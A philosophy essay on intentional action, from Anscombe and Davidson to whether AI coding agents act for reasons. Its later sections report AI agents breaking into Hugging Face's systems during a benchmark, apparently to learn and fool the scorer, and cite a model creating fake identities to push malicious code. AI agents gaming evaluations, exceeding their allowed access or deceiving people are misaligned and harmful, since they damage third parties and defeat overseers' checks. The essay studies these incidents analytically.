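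A causalist would explain the arm's movement by a want, a belief and an intention that existed beforehand and caused it. Anscombe's answers go outwards, from the arm to the pump and then to the people in the house, rather than back to anything earlier. Her order also reverses the order of physical causes, because the man moves his arm *in order to* kill the inhabitants, whose deaths are a later effect of that movement.

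Many true descriptions of what the man is doing have no place in this order. His pumping may be making a clicking noise, but if we ask him why he is making it, he may say he hadn't noticed. At some point in the order, his answers also stop describing what he is doing now. He may hope that better people will come to power, but he isn't yet bringing them to power, so this is only a further intention with which he pumps.

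Suppose instead that the man knows about the poison but says he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job. Then he isn't poisoning the inhabitants intentionally, though he may still be to blame for their deaths. But Anscombe doesn't think he can settle this just by telling himself so. Bringing the poison himself, for example, wouldn't be part of his usual job. He also can't be pumping in order to poison the inhabitants if he accepts that pumping won't poison them.

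### Knowing without looking

You usually know whether your leg is bent without working it out from a tingle in your knee. Anscombe calls this knowledge *without observation*, because you don't rely on a sensation that you could describe separately and treat as a sign. But Speaks points out that a dizzy person may know in this way that he is falling, and even that dizziness is making him fall, although he isn't falling intentionally.

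Practical knowledge therefore has to involve more. In *Causality, determination and necessitation in free human action*, Carr (2022) summarises Anscombe as holding that someone is doing something intentionally if and only if she is doing it and has practical knowledge both that she is doing it and of her end in doing it. The end may be the action itself, as when someone hums for no further reason. The dizzy man isn't falling for any end, so he doesn't meet the condition.

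This may seem to ask too much of animals, since Anscombe says that a cat can stalk a bird intentionally. Carr answers that the cat needs to be aware only of stalking the bird, which is in fact its end when it crouches. It needn't think of the stalking as its end, or of the crouching as a means. Carr takes this idea from Aquinas, who said that animals have an "imperfect" knowledge of their ends.

It is harder to see how the man at the pump could know without observation that he is replenishing the water supply, since this depends on what happens in the pipes. Anscombe rejects the view that he knows only his intention in this way and has to look to find out what is happening. She objects that what he knows without observation would then be something in his mind and not what he is doing.

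Anscombe compares a man who goes round a shop with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in his record. If the shopper's list doesn't match because he picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did. The shopper's list isn't a report of what he buys, so its authority needn't come from observation. This shows that a statement of what one is doing can go wrong in a different way from a report. It doesn't yet show that the shopper *knows* what is in his basket, since he can be guided by a list and still buy the wrong things.

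### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe takes her account of the difference from Aquinas. Observational knowledge is "derived from the objects known", whereas practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". The word "cause" is surprising from an opponent of causalism, but Singh reads it as Aristotle's formal cause, and quotes Schwenkler's 2015 statement of the same view. On this reading, the man's understanding of what he is doing unifies his arm's movements and the flow of water into a single action of poisoning the inhabitants, rather than setting his arm in motion. The form of a house similarly makes a pile of bricks a house.

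Mayr agrees with Schwenkler's 2019 book that practical knowledge is more than a formal cause of action. Anscombe says that practical knowledge is more than something we observe to be necessary for producing various results. Mayr takes her to mean partly that the agent wouldn't make the movements she makes without this knowledge. If so, practical knowledge is also an efficient cause.

The two readings are compatible. Suppose a cook is making a custard. Her understanding of what she is doing makes her stirring part of making a custard. It also affects how she stirs, since she would have stirred faster if she had thought she was scrambling eggs. On Woodward's account of causation, this difference is enough to make her understanding causally relevant. Anscombe could accept this and still deny that the cook's understanding is a separate, earlier event that started the spoon moving.

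Speaks makes a more basic objection, that Anscombe gets the order of explanation wrong. If someone asks how you can know without observation that you are walking to the fridge, the natural answer is that you are doing it intentionally. So the action's being intentional seems to explain the knowledge, rather than the reverse. Anyone who treats practical knowledge as a formal cause will reply that neither comes first, because knowing what one is doing is part of doing it intentionally. But then the knowledge can't be something separate that turns a movement into an action.

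### Breaking eggs and making an omelette

Michael Thompson develops the other half of Anscombe's account, the order of means and ends, in *Life and Action* (2008). *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks 2009) illustrates Thompson's main distinction. A *naive* explanation explains one action by another ("I'm breaking these eggs because I'm making an omelette"), while a *sophisticated* explanation mentions a state of mind ("I'm breaking these eggs because I want to make an omelette").

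A causalist will regard the naive explanation as shorthand for the sophisticated one. Thompson thinks the naive explanation is more basic, and compares the two to barter and money. People could exchange goods in a society without money, but money makes sense only where people exchange things. It would be absurd to insist that every act of barter is really two sales that cancel out. Likewise, we understand wanting to make an omelette through our understanding of making one. Breaking the eggs is part of making the omelette, which is already under way, so the omelette-making isn't an earlier event that causes the egg-breaking.

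Thompson makes a bold claim on this basis, that someone does something intentionally just in case she has done something else *because* she was doing it. He supports it with the example of pushing a stone:

1. Someone has intentionally pushed a stone along a path from α to ω.
2. In doing so she pushed it to β, about halfway along.
3. While she was pushing it to ω, she was also pushing it to β, and it is hard to deny that she was doing this intentionally.
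4. She pushed it to β *because* she was pushing it to ω.
5. The same argument applies to a point halfway between α and β, and so on without end.

Thompson concludes that every intentional pushing contains smaller intentional ones. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, objects to the third step of his argument. Suppose someone is pushing a stone along a path to her front door. If she had been told at the start to push it to a point chosen at random along the path, she might have had to find out where that point was. She doesn't need to know this to push the stone to her door, so she doesn't intentionally push it to that point, although it passes through it. Hornsby thinks Thompson treats one continuous activity as though it were a series of completed actions.

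Hornsby also describes Clare, who goes out running with no distance in mind. After a quarter of a mile, she notices distance markers and decides to run a mile. She runs the mile intentionally, but she didn't run the first quarter *because* she was running a mile. This case refutes the idea that the larger action must explain every part of itself, but it doesn't undermine most naive explanations. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost 2012) takes the middle position that agents themselves determine how their actions divide into parts.

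Naive explanation also offers an answer to Davidson's question about Mary, who phones her mother because it is her mother's birthday and not because she would like to borrow the car. On this account, she is wishing her mother a happy birthday and isn't arranging to borrow the car. But if she has barely said hello, nothing she has said yet shows which of these she is doing, and a causalist will say that her wants determine which it is. Speaks (2009), in *Some objections to naive action theory*, adds that Thompson's theory doesn't explain why someone who acts for a reason must believe that she is doing something. If naive explanations are more basic, this connection with belief needs an explanation too.

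### Must some actions be basic?

If Thompson is right, no pushing of a stone is a basic action, because each is done by way of a shorter one. Douglas Lavin argues in "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013) that causalists need basic actions more than they realise. As he describes their view, an intentional action is the sum of something that merely happens and something else in the mind. The part that merely happens must be free of means and ends, or the agent's reasoning would already be present in what was supposed to be just a movement. Causalists therefore need basic actions as the point where reasoning stops and mere movement begins.

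Lavin thinks that people who only set off their movements are alienated from what they do. He compares them to Marx's non-worker, who has an idea that other people carry out on the factory floor. If Mary only sets off the movement of her finger, another power carries it out, and she can at best watch.

Causalists who say that intentions guide movements throughout have a partial reply, because on their view the agent doesn't just start the movement and wait. Lavin asks them what guiding involves. If Mary slows her finger down *in order to* reach the switch gently, then the movement itself contains means and ends.

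The usual argument for basic actions is that without them nobody could begin to act, because to do anything, a person would first have to do something else, and something else before that, without end. This argument fails if the smaller actions are phases of the larger one. People can cross a room even though they must first cross half of it, and a quarter before that.

Hornsby rejects the inner-plus-outer picture as firmly as Lavin does, but she keeps a sense of "basic" that depends on knowledge. Someone who decides to walk to the park can simply set off if she knows how to walk and where the park is, without working out any further means. If doing each thing required knowing a further means of doing it, her reasoning would never reach anything she could do. Someone studying how people butter toast might divide Jones's buttering into separate strokes, but Jones needn't intend each stroke.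 This knowledge-dependent sense of "basic" seems to be the right one. It doesn't give causalists the mindless movement that Lavin says they need, because Jones is using a skill the whole time.

### Ten carbon copies and a doubtful cistern

Davidson gave the standard counterexample to the knowledge condition. A man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, or believe with any confidence, that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if the man is making ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

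Followers of Anscombe reply that an agent's practical knowledge is of what she *is doing*, not of what she will have done. If the man can check the sheets and go over the faint ones, he may well know that he is making ten copies, even if his first attempt fails. If he has only one chance and is unlikely to succeed, they can say that he would succeed by luck and therefore not intentionally.

This reply doesn't cover cases between the two. Schwenkler describes a man trying to fill a cistern that may be broken. If the cistern is sound, he seems to be filling it on purpose, but he doesn't know that he is. Even good basketball players often miss three-point shots. A player who makes one has only one chance at that shot and doesn't know, as the ball leaves her hands, that she is scoring, yet it is hard to call her success mere luck.

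Juan Piñeros Glasscock's "Practical Knowledge and Luminosity" (2020) gives an argument that doesn't depend on our intuitions about such cases. He adapts it from Timothy Williamson, who argued that there is hardly any condition we always know we are in when we are in it. Suppose the seal on a cistern wears away very slowly while a man pumps. At first he is filling the cistern, but an hour later all the water is leaking out, and he can't tell any second from the next. Then the argument runs:

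1. At the start, he is intentionally filling the cistern.
2. Whenever he is intentionally filling it, he knows that he is filling it.
3. If he knows this at one second, he is still filling it at the next. Otherwise his belief came too close to being false to count as knowledge.
4. Whenever he is filling it during this hour, he is doing so intentionally.
5. So he is still filling it at the end, which is false.

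Piñeros Glasscock blames the second step, the knowledge condition. A defender of that condition could instead reject the fourth step, on the grounds that just before the end the man no longer has enough control to count as filling the cistern intentionally, though a little water may still be collecting. This is plausible for the cistern, but the defender needs it to hold in every such series. Piñeros Glasscock thinks similar arguments also threaten weaker claims, including claims about basic actions and trying. For example, someone's arm might slowly go numb as she raises it.

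Davidson accepted a weaker condition, that an agent must know what she is doing under *some* description. The copier meets it because he knows at least that he is writing. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, observes that Anscombe's view is close to this. She grants that people often fail to achieve what they finally want, but says it is the "rare exception" for someone to be wrong about what he is doing under its more immediate descriptions. Speaks reports a version by Kieran Setiya that replaces knowledge with belief, on which anyone who acts intentionally is doing something she believes she is doing.

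The copier and cistern cases aren't counterexamples to these weaker conditions. But Speaks points out that the conditions don't tell us under *which* descriptions an action is intentional, as Anscombe wanted. Mary meets them because she knows that she is flipping the switch, though she is also unintentionally alerting a burglar.

Anscombe's order of means and ends handles these cases better than her knowledge condition. The copier makes ten copies intentionally because he presses hard in order to make them, whereas Mary doesn't flip the switch in order to alert anyone. But if the order can include ends that the agent doesn't know she is achieving, her knowledge can't be what places those ends in the order. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that practical knowledge resembles perceptual knowledge. Seeing something normally gives us knowledge of it, and not by accident, but we can see a thing without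 knowing that it is there.

### What moves the arm?

Anscombe doesn't deny that human movements have efficient causes. Mayr reports that in "The Causation of Action" (1983) she even allows that an intention can be one. If someone's settled intention always to do a certain thing leads her to do it directly, without thinking about the particular case, then the existence of the intention causes her action. The mental causes in Anscombe's earlier book, such as a face at the window that makes someone jump, are efficient causes too.

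Anscombe denies that the purpose of an action consists in such causes. Singh reports that she holds we can't explain "the teleology of conscious action" by treating a state of desire as its efficient cause. An objector might say that something in the agent's mind must have made the action intentional. Anscombe asks whether this was a separate experience that we could first identify and then discover to have that effect. She thinks that we can define it only by describing the intentional action, so it isn't a distinct thing that could cause the action. Davidson would reply that this repeats Melden's argument, and that two things can be distinct even if we need one to describe the other.

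In the same paper she argues that physics could rule out intentional action. If earlier events among the particles that make up our bodies fixed every later movement of those particles, she thinks, the particles would be the only real causes, and talk of people's thoughts causing anything would be only a convenient way of speaking. On Mayr's reading, this would undermine even her own account, because practical knowledge could no longer affect how people move.

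Mayr denies that this follows. He uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that lower-level states can fuse into a new state and no longer exist separately within it. Earlier physical events might make the fusion inevitable, but the new state would still produce the later effects, since its components would no longer exist separately to produce them. Nobody has shown that thoughts arise by fusion, but the possibility is enough to show that determinism among particles doesn't by itself prevent everything at higher levels from having effects.

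### Could Davidson agree with Anscombe?

Hunter thinks Davidson shared more of Anscombe's view than most readers have noticed. When Mary turns on the light, she believes that flipping the switch will light the room. She could believe this without ever flipping it, so the belief can exist beforehand and help to cause what she does. But she also believes, *of this very flipping*, that it is lighting the room. She can have this second belief only once the action is under way, so it can't start the action. Hunter takes it to be her awareness of what she is doing. Davidson's original definition of a primary reason conflates the two beliefs, since it mentions a belief that *this* action is of the favoured kind.

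This raises a puzzle about the climber whose hands go slack because his wish to drop his partner unnerves him. He may not notice his hands opening, so if Davidson required awareness of what one is doing, he could have said that it was missing. Hunter shows why adding awareness wouldn't have been enough. Suppose the climber also wants to move the rope to a lower piton, which involves loosening his grip. His fright opens his hands, and he believes that he is loosening his grip, but his belief is correct only by coincidence.

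Hunter therefore suggests that the same want and belief must cause both the movement and the agent's awareness of it. Even this may not be enough, because the climber's wish might unnerve him so badly that it both opens his hands and convinces him that he is letting go on purpose. Anscombe would have expected this problem, since she wrote of Davidson's search for the right causal connexion that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'". Whatever the connexion, she thought, we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end.

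Davidson came closest to Anscombe when he considered identifying a brief action with a judgement that the action is desirable. Hunter points out that if this judgement is also the agent's awareness of what she is doing, then acting is a kind of self-knowledge. Davidson never drew this conclusion, and he would still have said that wants and beliefs cause the action. He could accept Anscombe's order of descriptions and most of what she says about awareness, but not her claim that acting for an end doesn't consist in being caused to act.

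Cases of self-deception favour Davidson. If Mary tells herself that she is phoning because of the birthday, he can still say that her wish for the car moved her. Singh thinks Anscombe must deny that such a mistake is possible, because on Anscombe's view only the agent's own understanding of an action determines her reason for it. Even if psychoanalysis later persuaded Mary that she had phoned about the car, Anscombe wouldn't count this as discovering the reason she had acted on. Speaks sees no solution to this problem. Anscombe could answer that Mary's sincere words aren't the only sign of how she understands the call, just as the man at the pump can't make his intentions whatever he says they are. If Mary brings up the car within a minute and hangs up when her mother says she has sold it, she understood well enough what she was doing. But this answer implies that "practical knowledge" includes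 things that Mary would sincerely deny.

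## What would an artificial system need in order to act intentionally?

Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to fix a program that crashes when it reads the date 29 February. The system consists of a language model, which produces text, and software that runs any commands in the text and returns the results to the model. Over several hours, the system opens files, writes a list of steps, adds a test that reproduces the crash, and edits the date-reading code until the test passes. Programmers call such a system an agent, but Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often use the word without implying that the system has a subjective point of view or any serious moral responsibility. So we can't tell from the name whether the system edits the code on purpose.

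### Predicting beliefs and finding them

A causalist will look for states in the system that do what Mary's belief, desire and intention do when she phones her mother. The belief might be that the crash comes from the date code. The desire could combine the system's registering that the user wants the program fixed with a standing tendency, from training, to do what users ask. If the system also has an intention of Bratman's kind, it will treat the repair as settled and plan around it, and the written list of steps may help it do this for hours.

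Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute beliefs and desires to a system without looking inside it. We take the *intentional stance* towards something when we work out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way has beliefs and desires by definition. A programmer who expects the coding agent to open the file named in the error message will usually be right, and nobody could predict this as easily from the billions of numbers in the model.

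List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats such predictive success as evidence that a system has beliefs and desires, not as what having them consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. The difference matters for a machine Ned Block described in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table. The machine has beliefs if being predictable is enough for having them, but not if beliefs are inner states that combine to produce behaviour.

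Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce text that fits statistical patterns and may give contradictory answers when someone rewords a question. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that a system trained only to predict text could still develop beliefs, since representing the world accurately helps with prediction. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

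That finding shows that a model contains information, but a belief must also affect what the system does. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a test from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, on which a belief must combine with different goals and other information, and change in the light of new evidence. If the coding agent believes that a function fails on 29 February, the same state should help it repair the function or warn the user, and should change once the agent finds that someone else has repaired it. Levinstein and Herrmann seem right that whether AI systems have such states is largely an empirical question.

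### From the plan to the edit

The states must also produce the behaviour in the right way. List requires an agent's mental states to be *difference-making* causes of its actions, which means that:

1. Without the state, the agent wouldn't perform the action.
2. With the state, in other similar circumstances, it would.

These conditions don't rule out deviant causal chains, since both would hold for Davidson's climber if his wish always unnerved him. Similarly, suppose the coding agent plans to delete a corrupt file and writes such a long note about the plan that the disk fills up. The operating system then deletes the file to make room. The plan caused the deletion, but the agent didn't carry out the plan.

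In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) turn Davidson's conditions into a formal model. Probabilities for states of the world serve as beliefs, preferences for certain observations serve as desires, and the system combines the two to choose an action. An observer can make sense of each choice by tracing it back to these probabilities and preferences, but a machine running the model could still fill its disk.

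The causalists' repairs work as well for artificial systems as they do for people. If the plan had named another file, the full disk would still have led to the deletion of the same one, so the deletion wasn't sensitive to the plan's content. Shepherd's condition, that behaviour must repeatedly and flexibly match the agent's plans, is easier to check for software than for climbers, because engineers can restart a system from the same point hundreds of times.

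Some philosophers also require that an agent have a choice. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to", which resembles the idea of a two-way power. A computer may seem to fail this condition if its exact state fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The coding agent's beliefs and goals may allow it either to repair the date code or to replace it, even if the exact state of the chips allows only one outcome. Steward would object that the outcome was already settled, however roughly we describe the system. A pinball's path is also open if we describe the ball roughly enough, so List has to rely on his other conditions to explain why the coding agent has a choice and the pinball does not.

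### Whose end is it?

Aristotle contrasted living things, which have a source of change in themselves, with artefacts such as beds. The coding agent is an artefact, and a user gave it the end of fixing the program. But a human builder who puts up a house only because a client ordered it still builds it for the sake of shelter. He also has ends of his own that explain why he took the job, such as earning a living. The coding agent may have nothing comparable except its trained tendency to do what users ask.

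Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls a coding agent that works for a developer "delegated" because it acts under authority that the developer can revoke. The term describes who is in charge, but not whether the agent's goal guides what it does.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the right kind of training can give a system goals. A function isn't enough, since the heart has one and isn't an agent. Butlin thinks an agent must have learned to produce its outputs because they help it do well over a whole series of exchanges with its environment. He compares two systems:

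- AlexNet labels pictures. In training it received the correct label after each guess, and its guesses had no effect on which picture came next.
- DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. Its moves changed what it saw next, so it could learn to make a move that scored nothing but led to a better position.

After each move, DQN adjusts its estimate of the move's value in the direction of

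*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for move *a* in situation *s*. *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best move in the next situation, and *γ* discounts later rewards. Suppose a move scores 0, its old estimate is 4, the best next move is estimated at 10 and *γ* is 0.9. The result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises although the move scored nothing. Over many games, credit for points passes back to the earlier moves that made them possible.

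Butlin concludes that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. He also denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs in training don't affect their later inputs. The coding agent may be different, because if its developers rewarded it for passing tests at the end of long tasks, it may have learned to write a test early because that led to success later. It would then meet Butlin's condition, even after training ended, since its outputs would still result from that history.

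But suppose the developers train a second model merely to imitate the first, and it behaves the same way. Butlin says this copy isn't an agent, just as he denies that Swampman would be one straight away. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead makes agency depend on a present ability to model the outcomes of various actions. The copy could have this ability. DQN seems to lack it, because it estimates how good a move is without representing what the move would lead to.

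Butlin's appeal to a system's history explains well how the system can acquire a goal that nobody wrote into it. It is harder to believe that only one of two systems acts when both compare the same options by the same steps.

### An agent in some respects

Dung doesn't look for a single dividing line. He describes agency along five dimensions, which apply to the coding agent roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What it measures | The coding agent |
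|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations and despite disturbances | Keeps working on the crash when an edit fails |
| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt, and relying on learning | Has learned a great deal, but starts only when told |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Changes files itself, though a person may supervise |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Plans over several hours |
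| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Disputed |

According to Dung, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat starts moving without a prompt, while the coding agent may plan further ahead, so neither necessarily has more agency overall.

An artificial system's need for a prompt seems to matter less to whether it acts intentionally than to whether it is autonomous. List compares a system waiting for instructions to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. People who work only when asked still work intentionally.

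On the last dimension, Dung disagrees with Butlin, who argues in later work that a system acts for reasons if it chooses actions by using a model of its environment, because it then represents facts that favour what it does. Dung objects that processes in a person's brain may also compare possible movements without her being aware of it, and that these shouldn't count as her reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons, but there must be if a cat can stalk a bird intentionally, as in Anscombe's example.

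### "Why did you change that line?"

If asked why it is changing a line, the coding agent may answer that it is repairing the date code. If asked why it is doing that, it may answer that it is fixing the crash. The man at Anscombe's pump gives his answers in the same kind of order. But developers train language models on many explanations by human programmers, so the model could probably give equally good answers about somebody else's edits. Fluent answers are therefore little evidence that the agent acts intentionally. A lack of answers wouldn't be much evidence against it either, because the cat can't give any.

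Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective suggests a better test, which is whether a system corrects its action or its statement when the two don't match. Suppose the coding agent writes that it is repairing the code that reads dates, but it has opened the file that prints them. If it then opens the right file, its statement works like the shopper's list, which his purchases have to match. If it only changes the statement to fit the file, the statement works like the detective's record of what the shopper buys. A summary that another program compiles afterwards from the log is also like the detective's record, even if it is accurate.

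The coding agent's answers to "Why?" could express practical knowledge if the same understanding of the task produces those answers and shapes its next edit, even if the agent also reads its own log to find out what it is doing. Reading the log looks like observation, but human programmers also look at the screen as they type.

### Does an agent have to keep itself going?

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, defines an agent as an organisation that helps to sustain itself by adjusting how it interacts with its environment, a condition that a better coding agent still wouldn't meet. Such an organisation must draw its own boundary and regulate its exchange with its surroundings according to norms. For example, a simple cell maintains its own membrane and dies if it stops taking in nutrients, so taking them in is good for the cell, whatever an observer thinks.

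The coding agent doesn't seem to set its own boundary or norms. Engineers decide whether the system is the model, one running copy, or that copy with its notes and tools. If the tests fail, the user is worse off, but the system carries on as before. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies these conditions to current language models and concludes that they are not agents.

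This view doesn't rule out artificial agents in principle. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde don't restrict agency to living organisms, and Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their conditions for agency don't mention being alive. An artificial system that really produced and maintained itself could qualify.

A hunger striker acts intentionally against her own survival. Those who think intentional action requires self-maintenance can reply that she is still a self-maintaining being, although this action doesn't maintain her. But if her goals can depart so far from survival, we need a reason to think that only self-maintaining beings can have goals. Butlin could add that a dog fetches a stick on purpose even though its owner chose which behaviour to reward. His opponents will answer that the reward works because the dog needs food, whereas a program's score doesn't matter to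 it.

That explains well why things matter to dogs. It explains less about intention, because a bacterium also maintains itself, and few people think it does anything on purpose. Self-maintenance might be necessary for intentional action, but it isn't enough.

### Acting, feeling and being to blame

List and Dung both define agency without mentioning consciousness. List thinks an entity could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. Dung allows that some kinds of agency may require experience. Whether a system has experiences also bears on how we should treat it. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad is arguably enough for something to matter morally.

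Acting intentionally may not be enough for moral responsibility. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada counts someone as morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish them for it. List thinks moral responsibility requires moral thinking, which great apes largely lack even though they plausibly make choices. So the coding agent might change a line on purpose and still not deserve blame if the change destroyed a customer's records.

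The customer may still want to know who is liable. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. He also distinguishes individual from collective agency and human from non-human agency, which gives eight types in all. A corporation is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency. The coding agent would be individual and non-human. Fourie classes both legal and moral agency of that kind as controversial, and he thinks AI is unlikely to meet the standard for moral agency.

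Fourie thinks the distinction matters more when a system takes steps that nobody told it to take. He cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, during a cyber-security test, created fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. It can be hard to attribute such steps to a particular person. But Fourie discusses intention only as part of moral agency, so his account doesn't cover Anscombe's cat, which has intentions without being a moral agent. The same might be true of the coding agent, and a legislature could make it liable without deciding whether it has intentions.

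### If we knew everything about the system

People may now disagree about whether the coding agent's states pass Dung's test for beliefs, whether its stated plan guides its edits, and whether later rewards shaped its earlier steps. These are factual questions, and engineers would know the answers if they found out what each of the agent's states does, how training produced it, and what the agent would do in any situation.

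The engineers still couldn't settle whether the imitation-trained model acts. Butlin and his opponents can agree on how it came to behave as it does and still disagree about whether action requires a certain history. The dispute between Dennett and List over Block's machine and the question of whether agents must maintain themselves are also about concepts. We needn't settle such disputes arbitrarily. Dung allows that we might choose a concept of agency because it is useful, though a concept that helps us predict the system's next edit may not help us decide what we owe the system.

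Even if we knew everything about the system's mechanism, we might not know whether it consciously feels anything, and philosophers disagree about whether acting requires such feeling. Hornsby also doubts that states and events could ever add up to someone's doing something. That doubt would remain however much we knew about the mechanism, as it would for Mary if we knew everything about her brain.

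## Can experiments show the reasons on which an AI model acts?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber-security benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Logs recorded much of what the agents did, but their reasons were harder to determine. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

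Each agent had to attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked in the specified way. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without attacking anything, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so if METR is right, the agents acted on a false belief, like Mary when she phones on the wrong day.

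METR's evidence is mostly what the agents wrote. Models of this kind produce a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work out what to do before doing it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they used other AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. An agent could have several labels:

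- 97 wanted information about the scorer, or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks.
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The labelling agents also picked a main motive for each, choosing the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and says that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated that attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the labelling, had also run about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning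 and collaboration*, a short summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also says that learning about the scorer was the reason agents wrote most often in their chains of thought.

Davidson's question about Mary's phone call applies here too. An agent can have two reasons for joining an attack, write both down, and act on only one. Given the figures, at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both leading motives. In a single passage, one agent that later coordinated the attack reasoned that it might find logs of earlier attempts at its task, that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had enough budget left to help others. Another wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", which would explain why it didn't stop but not what it hoped to find.

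The agents' behavior gives METR's answer some support. By the time of the attack they could already produce flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If they had wanted only a flag to submit, they could have stopped there. One agent assigning work to others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when those agents found no connection with the programs it was trying to replace, though it may just have run out of budget. In both cases we learn about an agent's aim by seeing what it does when the aim has already been achieved or turns out to be out of reach. Computer scientists have based formal definitions of intention on the same idea.

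### Would it still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed such a definition in 2018. They describe a decision by a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and they add the agent's probabilities and her utilities (numbers for how much she values each result). Roughly, an agent acts in order to influence a variable if, with that variable fixed at the value her action would give it, some other action would be at least as good for her. On their account, she intends to bring about a particular outcome if she acts in order to influence the relevant variable, the outcome is possible given what she does, and no other possible outcome is better for her.

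Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the main idea of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition but find a fault in the part about particular outcomes. Suppose a program recommends videos, scores points whenever the user is watching, and shows him addictive videos to keep him watching. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which scores highest, though the program can't make him fall asleep. The definition implies that the program intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep. This is backwards, because the program chose the addictive videos to keep him watching while he is awake.

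Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it. In symbols, let *a* be what the agent does, *a*′ something else it could have done, *Y* a set of outcomes of *a*, and *W* the circumstances in which *a* is meant to bring them about. The test is whether there is an *a*′ for which

E[*U*(*a*)] ≤ E[*U*(*a*′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as under *a*)]

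The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in circumstances *W*, the outcomes in *Y* were going to happen anyway. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if the formula holds and does not hold for any smaller *Y* or *W*. Without the last condition, we could add any irrelevant outcome to the set and count it as intended. The probabilities and causal links are those the agent believes in, even if they are wrong.

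In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage −4, and the loss of Alice's car −1, because he minds it a little. The insurer pays no matter how the fire starts, and any fire in the garage spreads to the car.

| What Bob does | What happens anyway | Insurance | Garage | Car | Total |
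|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the fire | Nothing | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Doesn't | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't | The insurer pays him | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Doesn't | Something else destroys the car | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Doesn't | The garage burns down by itself | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |

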